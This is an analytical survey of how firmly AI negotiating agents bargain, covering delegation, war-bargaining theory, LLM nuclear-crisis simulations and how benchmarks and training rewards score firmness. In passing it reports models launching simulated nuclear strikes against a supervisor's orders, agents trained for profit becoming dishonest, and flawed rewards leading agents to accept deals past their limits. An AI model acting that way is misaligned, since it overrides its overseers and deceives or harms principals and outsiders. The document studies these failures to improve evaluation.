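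Divided loyalty may not even protect outsiders, because principals can adjust for it. Suppose the factory seller knows its agent will ask for 19.2 million euros out of concern for nearby businesses. If the seller tells the agent that its floor is 15.6 million when it is really 12 million, the agent will ask for 21 million after all.

Loyalty doesn't require combativeness, though. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation*, a paper on legal practice, argues that opposing lawyers can be open with each other without capitulating or giving up zealous advocacy. A client can benefit from a lawyer who avoids wasteful fights and still presses for a good settlement.

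Developers have begun to set norms for how their models treat people the models don't represent. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and included harm minimisation, honesty and care among the other values. Principles like these rule out some tactics but allow a wide range of prices, since an honest and considerate agent could ask for half of the surplus or for most of it.

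Anthropic seems to be seeking more specific guidance. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company has consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other AI agents without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the work, and Anthropic declined to comment.

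A norm of this kind could solve the litigation game if both sides used models that followed it. Neither model would hide evidence, and each party would get $50. But a party that switched to a model that hid evidence would get $70 and leave the other with $15, so a developer that adopted the norm alone might lose customers. Gilson and Mnookin recall that when people complained about aggressive tactics at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, its chairman reportedly answered that clients like an aggressive firm.

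A regulator could bind all developers at once, or make principals pay for the harm. If the principal in the one-offer example had to pay *E* after every impasse, its own best demand would become (1 − *E*)/2. The regulator would need to estimate the harm to outsiders, but it wouldn't need to know either party's reservation value. But charging only one side would give the other more bargaining power, and too high a charge would push parties into deals that hurt them more than an impasse would hurt everyone else.

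A general duty to negotiate cooperatively would be harder to enforce. Gilson and Mnookin point out that judges struggle to verify violations of such a rule even when both parties know one has occurred. AI agents' message logs might help, but, like the eBay offers, they wouldn't show whether a party refused out of stubbornness or because it had reached a real limit.

Rules about procedure are easier to check. American law requires unions to give hospitals ten days' notice before a strike, so hospitals have time to arrange care, and no one has to decide which side should concede. A similar rule could require a hospital's AI purchasing agent to alert a person before it ends talks with the only supplier of an essential drug.

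## Crisis bargaining: when impasse means conflict

When talks between two hostile states break down, the states may be at war by the next day, whereas a hospital that breaks off talks with a drug supplier can usually resume them. War destroys part of what the states were bargaining over, so they can't return to where they started. Neither state can switch to another partner, as a company can when a supplier asks too much, and nobody can undo the deaths that follow a mistaken refusal. A state that demands territory in return for peace is also threatening war, so the other side has to judge both the terms and whether the threat is real.

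### Why costly wars happen

Wars are so wasteful that it is hard to see why rational leaders fight them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both should prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, both prefer peace when A's share is between

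*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

The losses both sides would suffer in a war create this zone of possible agreement, and larger losses make it wider. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred. It is not enough to show that both expected to gain from fighting, or that no world government stopped them.

Fearon's main answer is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reason to misrepresent them. If both people in the example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better information about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action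 against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning because Russia had reason to issue it whether or not it would fight.

Fearon's other answer is that states often can't bind themselves to keep a deal. A rising state may promise not to use its future strength against a declining rival, but nobody can enforce the promise, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Schelling's house buyer could win by making himself unable to concede, whereas here both states would benefit if the rising one could bind itself. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

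### How much risk of war to accept

Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1, and each would win a war with probability 0.5. War would cost A an amount *k*. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A demands a share *x*, and B either accepts or fights.

If B's cost is *c*, it expects 0.5 − *c* from a war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.5 + *c*. When A demands half or more, the chance of war is therefore

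*r* = (*x* − 0.5)/0.4,

and A can expect

(1 − *r*)*x* + *r*(0.5 − *k*).

This is highest when *x* = 0.7 − *k*/2, which makes the chance of war

0.5 − 1.25*k*.

| A's cost of war *k* | A's best demand | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
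| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The more war would harm A, the less A should demand. But A stops risking war altogether only when war would harm it as much as it could possibly harm B. These wars happen because A tries to get more than half. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't make any of them unavoidable, since both sides always prefer an equal split to war. When *k* is 0.1, A gains about 0.06 on average by trying to get more than half, and B loses about 0.12, before counting any harm to outsiders.

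As in the one-offer example, A loses little by demanding slightly less. With *k* at 0.1, asking for 0.60 instead of 0.65 lowers A's average result by about 1% and reduces the chance of war from 37.5% to 25%.

Talking first wouldn't necessarily help. If A asked for less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon shows that claims like this, which B loses nothing by making, don't change the risk of war unless A chooses its demand at random.

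### Threats that leave something to chance

To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways to do this. A state can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty for backing down, as when a leader makes a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. The house buyer's bet was a way of tying hands. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

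Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, found a similar advantage in practice. Formal alliances with nuclear powers, which tie the protector's hands, seemed to deter attacks on the weaker ally. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory, which is mostly a sunk cost, added nothing.

Nuclear weapons make some threats hard to believe, however firmly a leader states them, because few people would expect a state to destroy itself over a border town. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the state takes a step that could start a war by accident or through a loss of control, instead of threatening to start one deliberately.

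Suppose a state would lose 10 by giving in and 100 in a nuclear war. It would never choose war to avoid giving in. But a step with a 5% risk of war means an average loss of only 5, so the step is worth taking if it makes the other side back down. The state should accept at most a 10% risk, while one that would lose 20 by giving in could accept 20%. This contest, known as brinkmanship, favours the side that can tolerate more risk. It can also lead to war before either side gives in, because four steps with a 5% risk each carry a combined risk of about 19%.

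*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over those systems. That reduced control would also make it harder to stop the war if the threat failed.

### Does softness invite aggression?

A state that gives in to avoid one war may encourage the next demand. Suppose a second, identical prize comes up in the example, with *k* at 0.1, and A assumes B's earlier choice reflected its true cost of fighting. If B accepted the demand for 0.65, A will ask for 0.65 again, now with no risk of war. If B fought, A will conclude that B's cost is low and ask for only about 0.53. B therefore has a reason to fight the first time even if it would otherwise have accepted.

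This argument requires A to draw conclusions from B's record, and political scientists disagree about whether leaders do this. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and argued that a state that backs down rarely gets a reputation for weakness among its adversaries, who tend to attribute the retreat to circumstances. Daryl Press similarly found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several crises judged threats by the other side's current power and interests.

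Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They found that a state's past behaviour was closely related to whether others later started disputes with it. They also argued that studying decisions during crises misses the challenges that a reputation prevents from becoming crises. That is a good objection, but states that back down may also be weaker in ways the data don't capture, which could explain some of the link. Reputation probably matters somewhat, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify fighting over something of little value just to look tough.

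### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence the assessments and options that leaders see.

In the first widely cited test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated significantly early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare. The same paper reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes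 against a supervisor's orders.

Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run to 40. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
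|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side reached that level in 95% of the games. The figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into full war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

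In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would hold back and did, and its opponents took advantage. This seems to support the view that softness invites aggression. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Claude's strategy, like HardHeaded's in the 2011 tournament, beat other agents but did badly against itself.

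The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, so a concession was almost always a losing move. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and one included the claim that the side that struck first would probably survive. There were only 21 games, and the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour.

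Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions and found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, choosing from fixed options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose a strike in under 2%. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two sides. Even an independent 2% chance of a strike per choice would produce at least one strike in about 48% of games.

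Small changes to a scenario can also affect the result. The average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt matters, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

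In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In English, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level.

Communication reduced conflict in a simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models from three developers repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of games, almost always in the first round. The rate fell to 42.5% when the models could exchange public messages, and rose to 100% when they knew which round would be the last. The messages weren't binding, so a purely self-interested player might have ignored them. But the game rewarded a surprise attack more than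 peace and offered no way to divide a prize, so it is weak evidence of how models bargain.

Models may also look less flexible than they are when they have no way to bargain. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to some arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### From price haggling to a crisis

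An agent trained on price haggling learns in a setting where a failed deal usually costs little. In the example above, the best demand when war costs A nothing is 0.7. If the agent made the same demand when war cost A 0.4, it would still cause a war half the time, and A would get 0.4 on average instead of the 0.5 it could have had safely. An agent that had learned exactly the right firmness for a market could therefore be far too firm in a crisis.

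It is less clear whether agents carry their firmness over into crises. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. How much a model demanded in bargaining had no apparent relation to how often it cooperated. Twenty of the models also took few risks in a group of games that included chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way.

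Low risk-taking in chicken seems to conflict with Payne's results, but Affonso's games used abstract labels and had no story about allies or national survival. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* likewise found that language models accepted most offers in its trading games. Tendencies don't carry over reliably even within nuclear policy. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58% of answers about crises, more than any other model, but refused to cooperate in 69% of answers about arms control.

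These comparisons show that a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. They don't show whether training a model to haggle would change how it behaves in a crisis, but other research suggests that training for one context can affect behaviour in others. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on answers that were appropriate in one context, then tested them where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

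If bargaining habits learned in markets carry over to crises, their effect could depend on the training method. Bergemann and colleagues found that training on examples taught models to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for results, taught them to close deals. In a crisis, a model that holds out might reject an acceptable peace, and one that tries to close a deal might give in to a threat it should resist. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found dishonesty in agents trained to earn more. If that also carried over, a bluff could make the other side ignore a real warning, whereas in a market it might only lose a sale.

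*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a test of whether training on one kind of threat transfers to other kinds. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent learns to protect as if it mattered, so that anyone making threats will target it instead of something valuable. In one experiment, all of the training scenarios were labeled "threat execution is immoral" and none of the test scenarios were.

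A similar experiment, which none of these studies ran, could train one copy of a model to haggle firmly and another to haggle softly, then put both in the same crisis. Each copy would need to face the crisis many times, because the models Jensen and colleagues tested gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt in 24% of escalation cases.

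## Scoring firmness in evaluations

Most simple scores either rise whenever an agent gets softer or rise whenever it gets firmer. A researcher who uses one to compare a firm copy and a soft copy of a model in the same crisis has therefore decided which copy will score higher before running the test.

### Scores that favour an extreme

In the one-offer example, a delegate that demands a share *x* of the surplus earns its principal *x*(1 − *x*) on average and leaves the counterpart (1 − *x*)²/2. Joint welfare is the sum, (1 − *x*²)/2.

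| Demand *x* | Agreement rate | Joint welfare | Principal's surplus per deal | Principal's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The principal's expected surplus, which counts every impasse as zero, is highest for a moderately firm agent. Ranking agents by agreement rate or joint welfare would instead favour one that gives everything away, while ranking them by average surplus per completed deal would favour one that demands 0.99 of the surplus and fails to reach a deal 99 times in 100.

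A direct measure of rigidity, such as the Concession-Rigidity Index in *LLM Rationalis?*, can't serve as a score, because the right amount of rigidity depends on the situation.

### A combined score

The principal's expected surplus still ignores the counterpart and everyone outside the deal. An evaluator can include them by adding *w* times the counterpart's surplus and subtracting *E* for each impasse:

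*x*(1 − *x*) + *w*(1 − *x*)²/2 − *Ex*.

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2*x* − *w*(1 − *x*) − *E*, which is zero when

*x* = (1 − *w* − *E*)/(2 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1, the highest-scoring demand is about 0.27. Lowering the demand from 0.5 to this level reduces the impasse rate from 50% to 27% and the principal's expected surplus by 22%.

A better price still raises the score as long as *w* is below 1, since each euro that moves from the counterpart to the principal adds 1 − *w*. But the reward for a better price shrinks as *w* rises, while the loss from an impasse grows. The best demand is therefore sensitive to both numbers:

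| | *E* = 0 | *E* = 0.1 | *E* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| *w* = 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| *w* = 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

*E* is partly a matter of fact. A regulator or the people affected are better placed than either negotiator to estimate, for example, how much a failed drug purchase would harm patients. *w* is a judgement about how much of the principal's money the agent should give up for a stranger's benefit. A company testing its own purchasing agent would probably set *w* to 0, and one that owned both sides of a trade would set it to 1. A vendor whose model represents buyers and sellers equally often might choose something in between.

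Fixing one value of *w* in a benchmark means making this judgement for everyone who uses its ranking, including developers who train agents to score well on it. It would be better to publish the principal's surplus, the counterpart's surplus and the impasse rate separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

Separate figures would also show a pattern that a single total can hide. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a public budget. More capable agents increased the total gains and also took more from weaker counterparts. Such an agent just scores higher when *w* is 0, and when *w* is 1 the score doesn't reflect what it took from the weaker side, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

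### Floors, frontiers and products

An evaluator can avoid choosing *w* by setting a minimum standard, for example that an agent must close at least 70% of worthwhile deals. In the one-offer example, the best demand that meets this standard is 0.3. But under this standard, closing 71% of deals instead of 69% matters a lot, while closing 95% instead of 71% doesn't matter at all. The standard can also be impossible to meet, since some worthwhile deals will inevitably fail when the parties have private information. Strict minimums seem better suited to things a principal wouldn't trade for money, such as staying within the mandate and not lying.

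Another option is to plot each agent's surplus against its counterpart's and discard any agent if another does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. The remaining agents form the Pareto frontier. In the one-offer example, this removes every demand above 0.5. A demand of 0.8 earns the principal the same 0.16 as a demand of 0.2 but leaves the counterpart far less. Evaluators can therefore use the frontier to identify excess firmness without weighting the two surpluses, but they can't use it to choose among the demands from 0 to 0.5.

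The Nash product multiplies the two sides' surpluses. It is zero if either side gains nothing, so it penalises both extremes of firmness, and measuring one side's gains in different units doesn't change which outcome is best. An evaluator has to choose between averaging each side's surplus across negotiations before multiplying, which makes 1/4 the best demand, and multiplying within each negotiation before averaging, which makes it 1/3. The product doesn't account for people outside the deal.

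### Testing against a counterpart with known rules

In a real negotiation, or one between two language models, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a poor result came from the agent or from its counterpart. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in TERMS-Bench by having a program play the counterpart. The program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed formulas use these to set the probability that it accepts, walks away or makes a particular counteroffer. A language model words the program's messages but doesn't affect its decisions.

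Each agent plays the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price, half as buyer and half as seller. A third of the negotiations have no zone of possible agreement. A deal is possible in the other two thirds, and in half of those the counterpart is in more of a hurry. The counterparts come from six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's concessions and how much their messages reveal.

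Where a deal is possible, the main score is surplus efficiency, the average share of the zone that the agent captures, counting an impasse as zero. This score equals the agreement rate times the average share per deal, and Bergemann and colleagues rank models by the same product. Where no deal is possible, TERMS-Bench counts any agreement as an error.

Because the researchers know the counterpart's rules, they can also calculate a nearly optimal way to play. The calculation starts from the last round, where failing to agree is worth zero, and works backwards. In each earlier round, it compares the value of accepting the current offer, leaving, and proposing each possible price. The value of a proposal depends on the chance that the counterpart accepts it and the value of continuing if it doesn't. This reference policy isn't given the counterpart's limit, but it updates its probabilities for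 that limit after every move. It is also given the tone and posture behind each message, which a model has to infer from the wording.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency | Compared with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 72.9% |
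| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 56.6% |
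| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 22.2% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 42.7% |
| Program conceding 10% per offer | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 | 33.3% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 | 31.3% |

The agreement rate is almost useless for judging the twelve stronger models. Doubao closed the most deals of the twelve but captured the least surplus. Conceding slowly isn't enough to bargain well either. The three simple programs give up a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer, and the one that conceded most slowly got the worst terms and closed the fewest deals.

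GLM-5.1 was in one respect the firmest of the leading models, since it lost more deals than its closest rivals but got more from each deal it closed. It was almost tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on surplus efficiency. The combined score with *w* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1 would move it from second place to fifth, with a score of 0.814, compared with 0.843 for Opus 4.6. The gaps between second and fifth place are within the margin of error, but the choice of weights can change the ranking.

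When no deal was possible, nearly every model always walked away. Only Qwen3.6-Plus ever reached an agreement, in 0.17% of cases. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, but when none was, it sometimes went past its own limit, though it never reached an agreement. Doubao gave way quickly on price but kept to its limit. An evaluation that combined how hard an agent bargains and whether it keeps to its limit into one firmness score would miss this difference.

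### When words cost money

Two of the counterpart families send messages whose wording reflects the counterpart's stance, which should help an agent decide how hard to push. Two others are identical except that their messages are always neutral. All 13 models earned less when the messages were informative. The loss in surplus efficiency ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine models.

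Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made them bargain erratically. In a version with real products and price histories from Amazon, the loss shrank for all eleven models tested, perhaps because a public reference price was a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone.

Better information about the counterpart didn't reliably help. The researchers gave some models the exact probabilities that a perfect statistician would have calculated from the negotiation so far. This closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the reference policy. Giving it the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the rest, so its losses came mostly from missing information about the counterpart. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its gap when given the same facts. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 to be firmer might not help much, because the right firmness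 depends on facts it doesn't have. GPT-4o-mini would need to learn how to use the information it's given.

A separate set of 192 business scenarios measured regret, the share of achievable profit an agent failed to earn. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of that profit, the best fixed-concession program missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of its negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. It was too firm in some negotiations and too soft in others, but its average profit margin on closed deals didn't show either problem.

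### A reward that couldn't tell two zeros apart

Developers also use scores to train agents, so an agent can learn bad habits from a flawed score. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning. A model tried each negotiation eight times, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

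An attempt could earn up to 1.5 points for well-formed commands and consistent offers. It could earn up to 1 more point for the share of the surplus it captured, but none of that point if there was no deal.

Imitation raised the surplus share by 15 to 40 percentage points in every combination of model size, role and opponent, roughly doubling it in most. Deal rates usually fell, most sharply for the 14B model as a seller, which went from closing 97.3% of worthwhile deals against GPT-4.1 to closing 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then undid both changes. The same seller closed 99.0% of worthwhile deals, and its share of the surplus per deal was 40.2%, compared with 39.4% before any training.

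Multiplying share per deal by deal rate shows that imitation had made this seller too firm. The untrained model captured about 38% of the available surplus. After imitation, its share per deal was no higher than 68% in any price range, so it captured at most 34% overall. The same training helped the 8B model as a buyer. It had been so weak that imitation raised both its share per deal and its deal rate, and its overall capture against GPT-4.1 rose from 12% to 28%.

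The reward had no penalty for accepting a deal worse than the agent's limit. A seller with a floor of $40 that accepted $35 got 0 for the outcome, the same as for walking away. The points for consistency didn't fix this, because they depended on the agent's earlier offers and refusals, not on its limit. When no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller accepted a losing price from o3-mini, an opponent it had never trained against, in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

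Bergemann and colleagues also blame the reward for the fall in surplus share, since the buyer could earn points by closing a deal but never by walking away. That explanation seems incomplete. When a deal is possible, the surplus part of the reward equals, on average, the principal's expected share, which is highest for a moderate demand in the one-offer example. The reward should therefore have preserved any firmness that raised the expected share. Yet the 8B buyer's overall capture fell from 28% to about 14%, which is worse even by the measure the reward used. The buyer probably also had trouble learning good strategies against its one training opponent.

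Scoring a losing deal as a loss would fix the clearest flaw. Bergemann and colleagues suggest doing this, using more varied opponents, and teaching models to respect their limits before teaching them to earn more. Reinforcement learning can teach a model both to close deals and to earn well from them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sell to several buyers at once and compared it with 12 other models. Among the general-purpose models, those that closed more deals tended to earn less from each, but the trained model did well on both. A seller with several buyers can lose one and still sell to another, so the result may not carry over to a negotiation with a single counterpart.

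### Asking people which negotiation was better

Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can estimate them from people's preferences. AgoraBench, the set of simulated markets in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, scores a buyer on three things:

- its surplus, as a share of the gap between its limit and the seller's cost
- how far it brought the price down, as a share of the gap between the seller's opening price and cost
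- how closely the item it bought resembles the one it wanted

To set the weights, 180 people compared negotiations in pairs and picked the better one in each pair. The weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. The resulting score predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, at 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A score that matches what people like can still mislead a principal. Suppose a buyer has a limit of $500 and a seller has a cost of $300. If the seller opens at $520 and they settle at $450, the two price measures contribute 0.53 to the score. If the seller opens at $600 and they settle at $460, the measures contribute 0.61. The buyer pays $10 more but scores higher because the seller came down $140 from the opening offer instead of $70. The metric has the same weakness as the GPT-4o buyers who were more satisfied after a high opening offer.

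The third part also favours agreement. When there is only one product, any completed purchase scores the full 1.10, even at a price that leaves the buyer no better off, while a failed negotiation appears to score nothing. If the two price measures are treated as equal, these weights lower the best demand in the one-offer example from 0.5 to about 0.21. The surplus should already include how much the shopper wants the camera, though the lower demand may be reasonable for a shopper who wants it badly.

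The researchers also told agents how the score worked, so that they could use it while bargaining. The agents' scores and deal rates rose, as expected when agents know the test. To check that the improvement was real, the researchers also reported prices and profits and had another language model compare the negotiations.

### Scoring against a population

The value of firmness depends on how many counterparts are firm, as in the earlier example where firm delegates demand 0.7 and flexible ones adapt. An agent's score therefore depends on which opponents the evaluator chooses.

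Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by treating the choice of agent as a game in its own right. Their agents negotiate over how to divide items that each side values differently. The researchers use the results to estimate what each agent earns against every other agent, then look for equilibrium mixes of agents. An evaluator can then score a new agent against an equilibrium mix, which is less arbitrary than scoring it against whichever agents enter a tournament.

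However, a mix of delegates can be at equilibrium without being the best mix for the people they represent. Firm and flexible delegates earn the same at the equilibrium in the earlier example, so a test against that mix would rate them equally, even though everyone would earn more if all delegates were flexible. The evaluator also needs to report what the whole population earns.

### A test of calibration

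A well-calibrated agent is firm when that gets a better result and gives way otherwise. To test this, an evaluator can place the same agent in many situations and measure how far it falls short of the best response in each.

The one-offer example shows why no fixed level of firmness would score best in every case. In the table, an easy counterpart needs between 0 and 0.2 of the surplus, an ordinary one between 0 and 1, and a tough one between 0.5 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. In the last row, the counterpart is ordinary but each impasse causes a loss of 0.6, whether to the principal or to people outside the deal.

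| Situation | Best demand | Loss if demand is 0.2 | Loss if demand is 0.5 | Loss if demand is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy counterpart | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ordinary counterpart | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Tough counterpart | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Costly impasse | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Each of the three fixed demands is the best in at least one row, but none averages close to zero. An agent that reads its brief and adjusts its demand could average close to zero. The evaluator should report every row, because agents that would fail in completely different places have similar averages.

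A full test would vary at least five things: the width of the zone of possible agreement, including cases with no zone; the loss from delay; the harm to outsiders; the principal's loss in an impasse; and the type of counterpart. Four zone widths, three levels of delay loss, two levels of harm to outsiders, two levels of impasse loss and six counterparts make 288 combinations. With 25 negotiations for each combination, an agent would play 7,200 negotiations, four times as many as in TERMS-Bench.

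Narrow bargaining zones matter because weak bargaining is easier to see in them than in wide ones. Before training, Bergemann and colleagues' 8B buyer captured only 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini when its limit was in the lowest fifth. Delay also matters, since holding out takes time. If each extra round reduces a deal's value by 5%, a 60% share in round eight is worth 42% of the original value, less than a 50% share in round two. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* therefore reports the surplus before and after accounting for delay.

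A strategy can fail for different reasons with different counterparts. One program in the AgoraBench experiments raised its offer in equal steps from half its budget to its full budget. Patient sellers let the negotiation drag on until it ended without a deal, and impatient ones left early. An evaluator who saw only the low deal rate might recommend faster concessions in both cases, but a patient seller might just wait for the larger offers.

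The agent's brief has to include whatever it needs to judge the situation, such as the usual range of prices and what an impasse would cost. The best response it is scored against should use the same information. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) measures pricing agents against a benchmark that knows in hindsight what would have worked. That makes sense for comparing agents, but it overstates each agent's mistakes. In the ordinary row of the table, an agent with hindsight would average 0.5, while the best demand without hindsight averages 0.25, so a perfectly calibrated agent would appear to have lost half of what it could have earned.

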